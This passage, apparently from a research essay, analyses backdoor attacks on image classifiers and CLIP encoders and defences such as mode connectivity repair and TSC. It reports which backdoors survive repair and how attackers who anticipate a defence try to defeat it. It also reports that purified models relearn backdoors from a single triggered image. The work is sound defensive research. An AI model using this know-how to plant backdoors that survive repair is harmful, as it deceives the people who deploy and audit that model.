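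Research on averaging weights also suggests that connected models may use different features. Averaging the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy can produce a network that handles unfamiliar data better than either. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) explains this by supposing that the two networks have learned different features, which the averaged network combines. In one worked example, the pretrained network has two reliable features and four misleading ones, while the fine-tuned network has one reliable feature and six misleading ones, with none shared. This is a theoretical model with invented numbers, but if the explanation is right, straight low-loss paths between models with different mechanisms are fairly common.

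The results in *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) are more compatible with the confinement view. Groups of networks restricted to one basin made worse combined predictions than groups from several basins. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, narrowed the gap by recreating the multi-basin groups inside a single basin. So a basin may contain quite varied models that ordinary training doesn't find. A defender of the confinement view could argue that models without a backdoor are among them, but then something other than a barrier must explain why fine-tuning doesn't reach them.

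### Basins and algorithms

A LessWrong post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, argues against equating basins with algorithms. Its main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed networks that had learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder), and found that the circuits for the general method began to form almost at the start of training. The network was developing both algorithms while it seemed to be descending into one basin, whereas people often imagine that it wanders around the bottom of a memorising basin until it finds a way into a separate basin for the general method.

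The post expresses uncertainty about whether this applies to neural networks in general. But it fits a backdoored network rather well, because such a network also has two behaviours at once, and its clean loss depends on only one of them.

In the comments, one reader objected that studies of mode connectivity had found models in the same basin only when they generalised in similar ways. The reply was that these studies had tested for straight-line connection, which is a stricter test than connection by any path. Lubana and colleagues easily found low-loss curves between networks that used the cue and networks that didn't, but no straight low-loss paths. The post and the studies can both be right, because a connected low-loss region may contain many algorithms even if the straight lines within it mostly join similar models. But that tendency isn't enough to support the confinement view, since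 a straight low-loss path joins the CLIP models and they still differ in the behaviour that matters.

Another commenter defined a basin much more strictly, as a region where all the networks have the same internal circuits. Under that definition, two models in one basin work the same way. But a straight low-loss path between two models would no longer be enough to show that they share a basin, so the confinement view would still lack the evidence it needs.

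In the discussion, a commenter also questioned Lubana and colleagues' proof that some low-loss path always joins models with different mechanisms. The commenter noted that one of the two theorems behind the proof assumes a single solution up to reordering, and that the other seems to require a layer with two neurons for every training example. The curves that Lubana and colleagues found by experiment don't depend on the proof.

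### Forcing a barrier

Lubana and colleagues also intervened directly, using connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) to create a barrier between a network that relies on the cue and its fine-tuned copy. If barriers and mechanisms are linked, the copy should rely on something else. CBFT minimises the sum of three losses:

1. The clean loss, measured on 2,500 images without the cue, keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.
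2. The barrier loss picks a random point on the straight line between the new network and the original, and measures the loss there on images with the cue and their correct labels. It penalises any difference between this loss and 1. Without such a target, the method could raise the loss on the line indefinitely.
3. The invariance loss compares images with and without the cue. For each class, it averages the network's internal features over each group and penalises the squared distance between the two averages, so that the cue makes less difference.

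CBFT worked very well on CIFAR-10. When 60% of the original training images contained the cue, the random-image score was 8.75% after CBFT, which is about chance, and 83.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The CBFT network's accuracy was between 71% and 75% on images with no cue, a correct cue or a random cue, as we would expect if it ignored the cue.

The next table gives results for networks trained with 70% cued images, including versions of CBFT with one loss removed. All figures are percentages, and ordinary fine-tuning used the medium learning rate.

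| Dataset | Method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT without barrier loss | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT without invariance loss | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.3 | 99.6 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
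| CIFAR-100 | CBFT | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT without barrier loss | 40.2 | 99.9 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT without invariance loss | 35.7 | 64.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.6 | 96.6 | 42.7 | 58.7 |
| Dominoes | CBFT | 71.5 | 70.0 | 59.2 | 12.1 |
| Dominoes | CBFT without barrier loss | 77.4 | 94.2 | 65.8 | 29.2 |
| Dominoes | CBFT without invariance loss | 74.6 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 10.6 |

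CBFT was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the networks still did much better with the cue than without it. With 90% cued images, the random-image score was 46.0% after CBFT, not far below the 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and well above the 1% expected from guessing.

Without the invariance loss, accuracy on Dominoes was 74.6% when the cue was absent but only 28.2% when it was correct, because the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. Putting a barrier between two models can evidently produce a different mechanism that is no better than the old one.

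These results support the conjecture in its original direction, since networks trained to have a barrier did change their mechanism. They are weaker evidence on whether the mechanism can change without a barrier. The closest test is the version trained without the barrier loss, which still lowered the random-image score on CIFAR-10 from 78.6% to 18.6%. The published comparison gives only accuracies, so we can't tell whether a straight low-loss path still joined this network to the original. If one did, the mechanism changed a great deal within the basin. On CIFAR-100 the same version had almost no effect, so the barrier loss was essential there.

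The barrier loss may also work for a reason unrelated to barriers. It samples points along the whole line, and about 8% of them fall in the 10% of the line closest to the new network. At those points, it directly trains the new network to do worse on cued images, and the easiest way to do so may be to stop using the cue. An accuracy of around 70% on cued images is consistent with this. A cleaner intervention would raise the loss only in the middle of the line.

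CBFT isn't a practical defence against an unknown trigger, because both the barrier loss and the invariance loss need images that contain the cue. A defender who had triggered images could instead train on them with correct labels, much as Salman and colleagues removed a network's reliance on a yellow square by scattering the square over the fine-tuning images.

The defender might try to reconstruct the trigger instead. Abdelraheem and colleagues used a tool called DECREE to do this for their own method, and lowered the success rate of a BadNets-style attack on CLIP from 84.5% to 0.3%. But DECREE fails to detect the BadCLIP attack, so they had no reconstructed trigger to use against it. Forcing a barrier in the clean loss alone wouldn't solve the problem either, since it would move the network elsewhere in weight space without specifying which behaviour to remove.

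### An experiment that would settle the question

The necessary experiment has been done only in part. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* follows clean and backdoor loss from a backdoored model to its fine-tuned copy and beyond, but not to a fully repaired model. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* finds error barriers between backdoored and purified models and concludes that they lie in separate basins. These barriers support the idea that fine-tuning is confined to the backdoored model's basin only if they appear in the clean loss and result from removing the backdoor rather than from a large change in the weights.

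A researcher who knows the trigger could test this directly. They would start with a network whose backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. They would train one copy of this network on clean images and correctly labelled triggered images until the ASR was close to zero. They would train a control copy the same way, but with an unfamiliar pattern in place of the trigger, and stop when its weights had moved about as far as the first copy's. They would then measure clean loss and backdoor loss on unseen images along the straight line from the original network to each copy.

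A clean-loss barrier on the line to the repaired copy, but not on the line to the control, would favour the confinement view. If neither line had a barrier, the backdoor would have survived for some other reason, and the gradient of the clean loss along the line to the repaired copy would help to identify it. A gradient close to zero would support the view that clean data do not push the model in either direction. If the loss fell towards the backdoored end, clean data would favour the backdoored solution.

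Even if there is a barrier on one line, a backdoor-free model could still exist elsewhere in the basin. The researcher could look for one by reversing CBFT, training the network to ignore the trigger while penalising any rise in clean loss on the line back to the original. If many such searches failed, and the same method succeeded for backdoors that fine-tuning does remove, that would be good evidence that removing the surviving backdoors requires leaving the basin.

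## Can a trained curve between two models lead out of the backdoor?

Fine-tuning produces one new model close to the old one. A curve from the old model to a second one passes through many new models, and training the curve on clean data can keep nearly all of them accurate. Zhao and colleagues used this in a repair method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), which takes one model from the middle of such a curve. MCR did very well in their own tests but often failed in later ones.

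### Mode connectivity repair

MCR needs two backdoored networks of the same architecture. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs in separate runs on the same poisoned images. The defender then takes three steps:

1. Fix the two networks as the ends θ₁ and θ₂ of a Bézier curve.
2. Train the third point, θ_m, for 100 epochs on clean images, so that the clean loss is low along the curve.
3. Choose a value of t and use the network φ(t) in place of the originals.

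The chosen point can be close to one end of the curve. At t = 0.1, the repaired network is 81% θ₁, 18% θ_m and 1% θ₂, so most of it still comes directly from a backdoored network.

The next table gives the results with 250 clean images for each pairing of dataset and network:

| Dataset and network | t | Curve, clean accuracy | Curve, ASR | Fine-tuning, clean accuracy | Fine-tuning, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
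| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.1 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.2 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| SVHN, VGG | 0.7 | 87% | 9% | 89% | 30% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.2 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

The curve's clearest success was with the ResNet on SVHN, where it gave the same clean accuracy as fine-tuning but a much lower attack success rate. For the VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, but the curve was more accurate. With 50 images, its accuracy was 63%, against 46% for fine-tuning. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the curve removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did but lost six more points of accuracy. Both the dataset and the network evidently affect whether fine-tuning works.

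A real defender couldn't choose t by its ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. But most points between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the trigger in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which makes this less of a problem. The networks on the curve also mostly classified triggered images correctly, rather than giving them a different wrong label.

Random changes of a similar size did not work. Zhao and colleagues added noise to each weight, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two networks at that weight. On the CIFAR-10 VGG, this left an ASR of at least 91% and cut clean accuracy to between 21% and 24%. A network that damaged may give the attacker's label to almost any input, so its ASR is weak evidence about the trigger. The result does show that moving the weights a long way in an arbitrary direction does not repair the network.

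### How a curve can lose the backdoor

Training the curve constrains only the clean loss. A small example shows why this might be enough to lead out of the backdoor when the two networks come from separate training runs.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons. One responds to a dog in the picture and raises the score for "dog". The other responds to the trigger and raises the score for "aeroplane", the attacker's label. All these connections have a weight of 1. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Halfway along the straight line between the networks, each neuron responds at half strength to both the dog and the trigger, and has connections of 0.5 to both labels. A clean picture of a dog then gives each label a score of

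0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The mixed network has no basis for choosing between the two labels. Training on clean pictures of dogs strengthens the connections from both neurons to "dog" and weakens those to "aeroplane". The trigger then activates neurons connected more strongly to "dog" than to "aeroplane", so the backdoor is gone. In the original network, clean pictures didn't activate the trigger's neuron, so training on them couldn't have changed it.

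If the second network had its neurons in the same order as the first, every mixture would preserve the trigger's neuron. Based on this example, we would expect a curve to a fine-tuned copy to be much less effective at removing the backdoor than a curve to a separately trained network.

An experiment with an attacker who expects MCR supports the idea that clean training doesn't lead toward the backdoor. The attacker trained a curve and the models at its two ends on poisoned images until the backdoor worked at least 95% of the time everywhere along the curve. The defender received the two end models and trained a new curve between them on clean images. Most of the new curve between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 was free of the backdoor. Two curves with the same ends can therefore both work on clean images even if only one keeps the backdoor.

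However, plain fine-tuning also removed this backdoor. With 2,500 clean images, it gave 88% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 4.1%, compared with 90% and 3.8% for the curve.

### Failures in later tests

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced the Input-aware attack, in which a second network generates the triggers. A trigger made for one image usually doesn't work on another. The attacker has full control of the training process and trains the classifier and the trigger generator together.

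Nguyen and Tran then ran MCR on CIFAR-10 models with this backdoor. The attack's failure rate stayed close to the clean error rate along the whole curve, whereas a successful repair would make the attack fail nearly every time while keeping clean errors rare. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. With that gap, the trigger would still work 65% of the time on a model with a clean error of 15%. They describe the ends of the curve as two tampered models but don't explain how they made the second one.

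A broader comparison came from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They tested MCR against six attacks on a small network, a WideResNet, with 5% of the training data available for repair. In their main tests they used the same backdoored network at both ends of the curve. They also tried a fine-tuned copy as the second end. The table gives the ASR after each repair:

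| Attack | Fine-tuning | MCR, same network at both ends | MCR, fine-tuned copy at second end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Trojan | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Blended | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| Clean-label | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% |
| SIG | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Refool | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Average | 37.4% | 25.6% | 31.8% |

Trojan derives its patch from the network. The clean-label attack combines a patch with image noise and leaves labels unchanged, and Refool imitates reflections in glass. The Refool experiment used traffic signs, and the other two used CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was about 80% after each of the three repairs.

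A curve with the same network at both ends isn't really a curve. If both ends are θ_b, the Bézier formula becomes

φ(t) = [1 − 2t(1 − t)]θ_b + 2t(1 − t)θ_m.

Every point on the curve lies on the straight line from θ_b to θ_m, and none is more than halfway along it. Li and colleagues used the point t = 0.3, which is 58% θ_b and 42% θ_m. Because this version of MCR has no second solution to connect to, it is an unusual form of fine-tuning. It still left a lower ASR than ordinary fine-tuning for five of the six attacks, so some of MCR's benefit may come from training a range of mixtures rather than from a second basin.

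The curve with a fine-tuned end did no better, and for Blended it did worse than a fine-tuned network alone. At t = 0.3, that curve takes 49% of its weights directly from the backdoored end and only 9% from the fine-tuned end. A defender who has weakened the backdoor by fine-tuning may restore part of it by moving back along the curve.

Li and colleagues suggest that complicated, noisy triggers make the curve harder to train. A shortage of clean data also mattered, because MCR removed nearly all of the six backdoors when it had 20% of the training data. Their own method trains the backdoored network to attend to the same parts of an image as a fine-tuned copy does, and it left an average ASR of 7.2% with only 5% of the data.

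### One basin or two?

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested MCR more widely and found that it often had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, it reduced the Blended attack's ASR only from 99.6% to 99.0%. They describe MCR as drawing a curve from the backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy, which is the version Zhao and colleagues proposed for a defender with only one network.

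They attribute this to the two ends lying in the same basin. For SSBA, they plotted the losses around the curve and found that the backdoor loss stayed low all along it. Two separately trained networks would usually lie in different basins, so the curve between them would have to leave the region where the backdoor works.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the differences between the studies. Zhao and colleagues used only BadNets-style patch triggers, while Peng and colleagues found the most complete failures with other triggers. When Peng and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with BadNets and poisoned 10% of the images, as Zhao and colleagues had, MCR cut the ASR from 93.9% to 2.0% and kept 91.0% clean accuracy. So MCR didn't need separately trained ends to work against that attack.

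Zhao and colleagues' test with one backdoored network can't show whether a trained curve leads out of the backdoor. Fine-tuning the network on 2,000 clean images had already removed the backdoor before they trained the curve, so the points near the fine-tuned end were bound to look repaired.

The choice of network matters too, even when everything else about the attack and repair is similar. These are the attack success rates that Peng and colleagues found after MCR on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned:

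| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.6% | 55.2% | 70.2% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Input-aware | 95.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| LF | 97.3% | 1.0% | 22.2% |
| SSBA | 92.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| WaNet | 20.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

MCR removed most of the BadNets backdoor from the ResNet but not from the other two networks. It removed most of the Input-aware backdoor from those two networks but not from the ResNet. The share of poisoned images also had a large effect. For SIG on the ResNet, MCR left an ASR of 1.3% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the images and 95.8% when the share was 5%. Both ends of the curve may well have been in one basin in all of these cases, yet the results ranged from near-complete success to near-complete failure.

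For a fair test, a researcher would train two networks separately on the same Blended images, then train one curve between them and another between one of them and its fine-tuned copy, using the same clean images, number of epochs and value of t for both. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a repair method by Peng and colleagues, comes close to the missing test because it starts from the same backdoored network but changes the second endpoint of the curve. It uses permutation symmetry to make that endpoint from the backdoored network, which is the only network the defender has.

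Each round works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and reorder the neurons in each layer so that they match the original as badly as possible. TSC compares the neurons' activations on clean images and uses a standard matching algorithm to find the order.
2. Train a Bézier curve on clean data between the original and the reordered copy.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4, which is 36% original, 48% trained point and 16% reordered copy.
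4. Reorder this network's neurons to match the original as well as possible.
5. Train a second curve from the original to the realigned network, and again take the network at t = 0.4.

TSC then fine-tunes the result for five epochs at a very low learning rate and uses it as the starting network for the next round. TSC runs three rounds for ordinary classifiers.

Reordering alone doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes the mixtures in step 2 combine neurons with different functions, as in the dog and trigger example. The first curve therefore damages both the clean behaviour and the backdoor, and clean training repairs only the clean behaviour. The second curve recovers more of the lost accuracy by mixing the damaged network with the original after their neurons are back in corresponding positions.

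For SSBA, the backdoor loss rose sharply along the first curve but stayed low along the MCR curve from the same backdoored network. This is good evidence that the choice of second endpoint matters for that attack, but it doesn't show that the change of basin is the reason, because the reordered copy is also much farther from the backdoored network than a fine-tuned copy is. If a network's neurons have unrelated weights, moving every neuron to a new position changes the weights by about 1.4 times their overall size.

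TSC also involves much more training than MCR. It runs three rounds of two curves each, at 200 epochs per curve, for a total of 1,200 epochs, while MCR trains for 200 in the same comparison. With 5% of the data, 1,200 epochs use as many images as 60 passes through the full training set, compared with 100 passes for the original CIFAR-10 training. Peng and colleagues found that one round at t = 0.4 wasn't enough, so TSC needs the repetition, and a fairer comparison would also repeat MCR.

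### What TSC removes and what it costs

The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in per cent. The percentage after each attack's name is the share of training images that the attacker poisoned. ImageNet100 has 100 classes from ImageNet. "Flat BadNets" is BadNets trained with Pham and colleagues' method for making backdoors durable.

| Dataset and attack | Before repair | MCR | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
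|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets 5% | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 7.6 | 92.2 / 3.5 | 89.3 / 1.7 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended 5% | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 93.0 / 29.6 | 90.7 / 7.7 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended 1% | 93.8 / 94.9 | 93.6 / 93.1 | 93.0 / 49.4 | 90.0 / 36.2 | 91.1 / 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA 5% | 93.3 / 94.9 | 92.9 / 92.1 | 92.7 / 2.9 | 91.3 / 2.1 | 89.4 / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, flat BadNets 5% | 90.8 / 93.5 | 92.3 / 91.8 | 92.2 / 60.0 | 91.3 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.1 |
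| ImageNet100, BadNets 1% | 84.6 / 99.9 | 85.1 / 99.9 | 83.9 / 24.1 | 72.8 / 0.3 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet100, Blended 1% | 84.9 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.6 | 83.9 / 82.0 | 69.2 / 0.5 | 75.9 / 6.4 |

Peng and colleagues count a repair as successful if it brings the ASR below 15%. On CIFAR-10, they tested 35 combinations of attack and poisoning share in which the ASR started above that level. TSC succeeded in all 35, SAU in 31, FT-SAM in 20, fine-pruning in 10 and MCR in 5. The threshold is generous, though. TSC left the Narcissus attack with an ASR of 14.5%, so the trigger still worked about one time in seven after the repair.

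TSC is reliable but lowers clean accuracy. Removing the Blended backdoor reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 points on ImageNet100. SAU lost even more on ImageNet100, while FT-SAM kept nearly all the accuracy but left most of the backdoor. None of the methods in the table removed the ImageNet100 Blended backdoor without a large drop in clean accuracy.

TSC lowered clean accuracy even on networks without a backdoor, by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100. Networks with the Blended backdoor lost more, which might mean that this backdoor is hard to separate from the features the network uses for ordinary images.

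Increasing t, up to 0.5, or running more rounds removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy more. Backdoors tended to disappear in fewer rounds when more of the dataset was poisoned. With 10% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, one or two rounds were often enough, while some attacks that poisoned only 1% needed all three.

Peng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TSC. This attacker reorders a copy of the backdoored network, then trains both networks and the curve between them on poisoned data, so that the backdoor works along the whole curve. TSC still reduced the ASR to 7.3% for Blended on CIFAR-10 and 9.6% on ImageNet100. In a plot for BadNets, the defender's first curve avoided the region the attacker had prepared. Clean training does not keep the curve in that region, and the defender may choose a different reordering from the attacker's.

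### Image encoders

TSC needs only the network's usual training method and some clean data, so it also works on encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for other models to use. Peng and colleagues tried it on encoders trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and trains the encoder to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. The BadEncoder attack makes the features of any image containing the trigger resemble those of the attacker's target class.

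They measured the damage by training a simple classifier on each encoder's features. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, each tested on three classification tasks, TSC cut the ASR from about 99% or more to between 1.7% and 10.3%. MCR was also fairly successful here, removing the backdoor for STL10, a set of everyday photographs, and for traffic signs, but it left an ASR of 66% and 34% in the two tests on house numbers. TSC usually reduced accuracy more than MCR did. On STL10, TSC lowered the ImageNet encoder's accuracy from 94.9% to 87.0%, while MCR lowered it to 90.2%.

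The contrast was much greater for CLIP, where MCR left an ASR of at least 96.6% in every test and TSC left at most 5.3%. The clean data were about 120,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a far smaller collection than CLIP's original training data. The next table gives CLIP's clean accuracy when it classified images by comparing them with the class names, without any further training:

| Images | Before repair | After MCR | After TSC | ASR after TSC |
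|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 94.1% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 0.9% |
| Food | 67.7% | 66.5% | 61.7% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Traffic signs | 29.9% | 24.7% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| Pascal VOC photographs | 71.2% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 1.5% |

Accuracy fell by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but rose on Pascal VOC. Peng and colleagues think this is because the MS-COCO photographs resemble those in Pascal VOC and differ greatly from CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs. The repair apparently preserves what the clean data cover and may erase other abilities along with the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues lost much less accuracy when they removed backdoors from CLIP by moving the weights in a straight line, but they needed triggered images and tested different tasks and attacks.

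### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove TSC "amplifies the loss on poisoned samples". Their theorem gives a weaker result, an ordering of upper bounds on the loss.

They write the curve between networks A and B as

γ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B + 2t(1 − t)θ̃,

where θ̃ is the distance and direction of the trained point from the midpoint of the two ends. For an input x, the first-layer features on the curve can differ from A's by at most

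tM₁ + 2t(1 − t)‖W̃₁‖‖x‖.

Here M₁ is the difference between the first-layer features of A and B, and W̃₁ is the first-layer part of θ̃. If t is 0.4 and ‖W̃₁‖‖x‖ is 5, the limit is 2.4 when the features are identical and 6.4 when they differ by 10. The proof extends such limits through the later layers to the loss.

It follows that if B's features are closer to A's than C's are in every layer, the limit U on the average loss is lower for the curve from A to B. The theorem also assumes that the trained deviations θ̃ of the two curves have equal norms in each layer, and likewise the weights of B and C. In symbols,

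L_AB ≤ U_AB, L_AC ≤ U_AC and U_AB ≤ U_AC.

This doesn't imply that L_AB is lower than L_AC. For example, L_AB could be 0.5 with a limit of 2, while L_AC is 0.1 with a limit of 5. All three inequalities then hold, but the curve with the higher limit has the lower loss. A higher limit on the backdoor loss allows the backdoor to fail but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The limits are probably loose in practice, because the proof adds the effects of the mismatch and of θ̃ as if they always worked in the same direction. Training adjusts θ̃ to reduce the loss, often by making the two effects cancel. Garipov and colleagues had already shown that curves between separately trained networks, whose neurons don't match, can have nearly constant loss.

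The theorem also applies equally to clean and triggered images. If reordering the neurons raised the loss just by raising the limit, it would reduce clean accuracy just as much. The effects differ because the defender trains θ̃ only on clean images. The theorem doesn't include that assumption, so the support for TSC comes from its experiments.

### Basins, gradients and distance

The SSBA results give the confinement view some support, since a curve to a fine-tuned copy kept the backdoor and a curve to a reordered copy lost it. But MCR also removed several backdoors when both ends of the curve were probably in one basin, or were even the same network. So a model can stay close to the starting solution and still lose the backdoor, as the experiments by Pham and colleagues had already suggested.

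TSC's second stage is a further problem for the strong form of that view, because Peng and colleagues describe it as merging the networks in the original basin. If that is correct, the repaired network has lost its backdoor but still shares a clean-data basin with the original. The first stage would then be an indirect way to reach a solution that ordinary fine-tuning can't find, even though no barrier surrounds it. Other repaired networks may be different, since *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* reports error barriers between them and the backdoored originals.

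The contrast between the two kinds of curve fits rather well with the view that clean data don't push the backdoor's neurons to change. A mixture of a network and its fine-tuned copy already classifies clean images correctly, so training has little to correct. Mixing mismatched neurons causes many errors on clean images and makes the backdoor's neurons respond to those images, so training on clean data then pushes those neurons to change. On this account, TSC works because it first worsens the network's fit to the clean data. The loss of accuracy along its first curve is consistent with this, but Peng and colleagues didn't measure the gradients of the backdoor neurons.

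If backdoor regions are narrow, a distant second endpoint should help simply because each step along the curve moves the model further. MCR left the flat version of BadNets with an ASR of 91.8%, compared with 7.6% for ordinary BadNets on the same kind of network, while TSC removed both. This fits the idea that flat backdoors survive small movements but not large ones. But models with flat backdoors also have smaller gradients on clean data, so the comparison supports the no-push view as well.

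A researcher could separate the effect of distance from that of mixing neurons by comparing the backdoor loss at points on the MCR and TSC curves that are equally far from the backdoored network and have similar clean accuracy. If distance alone explains the results, the backdoor loss should be about the same on both curves.

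## Have repaired models really left the backdoored region?

Researchers usually judge a repair by the ASR it leaves, but a low ASR doesn't show how close the model still is to having a working backdoor. In the earlier two-weight example, the model follows the trigger as long as the weight b is above 0.7. A repair that lowers b from 1 to 0.69 and one that lowers it to −0.5 both bring the ASR to zero. But after the first repair, further training that raised b only slightly would restore the backdoor.

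### Retraining the repaired models

Min, Qin and colleagues tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to bring the backdoor back. They trained each purified CIFAR-10 model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The few triggered images came from the original attack: ten for SSBA, five for BadNets, two for the clean-label attack and one for Blended. They kept these numbers low because more triggered images would noticeably raise the ASR even of a network that never had a backdoor.

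They tested five repair methods: ANP, FST, I-BAU, BTI-DBF and FT-SAM. ANP prunes neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, and FST forces a shift in the network's features. I-BAU trains the network to resist artificial triggers, much as SAU does. BTI-DBF tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger, then trains the network on correctly labeled images that contain it. For comparison, they also retrained networks that had never had a backdoor, and networks given an "exact" repair, in which the defender adds the real trigger to 10% of the clean images and fine-tunes on them with correct labels.

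The table gives averages over the four attacks for a ResNet-18, with 5% of the training images poisoned:

| Repair | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact repair | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
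| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |

After repair with FST, models had an ASR as low as that of models that never had a backdoor. But a single triggered image among the 1,000 raised the ASR of the FST-repaired Blended model from 0.8% to 99.9%. Across all the settings Min and colleagues tried, the ASR returned to an average of about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST.

There were exceptions. The BadNets backdoor returned to only 18% in a ResNet-50 after I-BAU. The Blended backdoor stayed below 1% after ANP when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the images.

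Most of the repaired models relearned the backdoor from far too few examples to teach it to a never-backdoored network, which is good evidence that they had kept something of it. The success of exact repair is a little harder to interpret. After retraining, the exactly repaired models followed the Blended trigger 4.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for never-backdoored networks. Exact repair teaches models to give the right answer when the trigger is present, so some of their resistance may come from that training rather than from the absence of a backdoor.

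### Where the backdoor comes back

To find out why exact repair lasted, Min and colleagues interpolated in a straight line from the backdoored model (t = 0) to each purified model (t = 1) and measured the ASR of the mixtures. As they moved back from an ordinary purified model, the ASR passed 20% by the time t fell below about 0.5. With exact repair, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor returned only when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model (t < 0.2).

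The two-weight example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose an ordinary repair lowers b from 1 to 0.4, and exact repair lowers it to −0.5. The values of b along the two lines are

ordinary repair: b(t) = 1 − 0.6t

exact repair: b(t) = 1 − 1.5t.

The first reaches 0.7 at t = 0.5 and the second at t = 0.2. Retraining has to raise b by 0.3 to restore the backdoor in the first model and by 1.2 in the second.

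Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, when the ASR is low but the model is still close to the backdoored one. Their measurements fit this, but t gives position as a fraction of the line's length, and the lines may differ in length. If the backdoor returns at t = 0.5 on a line 40 units long, the purified model is 20 units from the point of return. If it returns at t = 0.2 on a line 10 units long, the distance is 8 units, so the second model could be easier to push back.

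BTI-DBF shows how much the accuracy of the trigger matters. It works much like exact repair, except that it trains against a reconstruction of the trigger. This left an equally low ASR, but the reconstruction was evidently not accurate enough to keep the backdoor from coming back, and the ASR returned to 92% on average.

### A barrier on triggered images

Min and colleagues also interpolated between the exactly repaired models and those repaired by other methods. The interpolated models did not respond to the trigger anywhere along these lines. But the researchers found large error barriers on the lines from the backdoored model, and concluded that backdoored and purified models lie in "two distinct loss basins".

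The error in these curves is the backdoor error, the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. It is low for the backdoored model and high for the purified one by construction, because lowering the ASR is what a repair is for. Suppose the backdoor error is 1% at the backdoored end and 98% at the exactly repaired end, and has already reached 98% at t = 0.2. The straight-line average of the two ends at that point is

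0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 98% = 20.4%.

The curve is therefore 77.6 points above the average of its ends, which is a very large barrier by that definition. But the error never rises above the higher end, so there is no barrier by the other definition. *BUMP* (2026), like *Git Re-Basin*, avoids this problem by comparing only models with about the same loss.

The backdoor works at one end, stops working somewhere along the line and doesn't start again. Exact repair produced its models by fine-tuning on correctly labelled triggered images, so this fine-tuning evidently moved them from one end to the other without difficulty.

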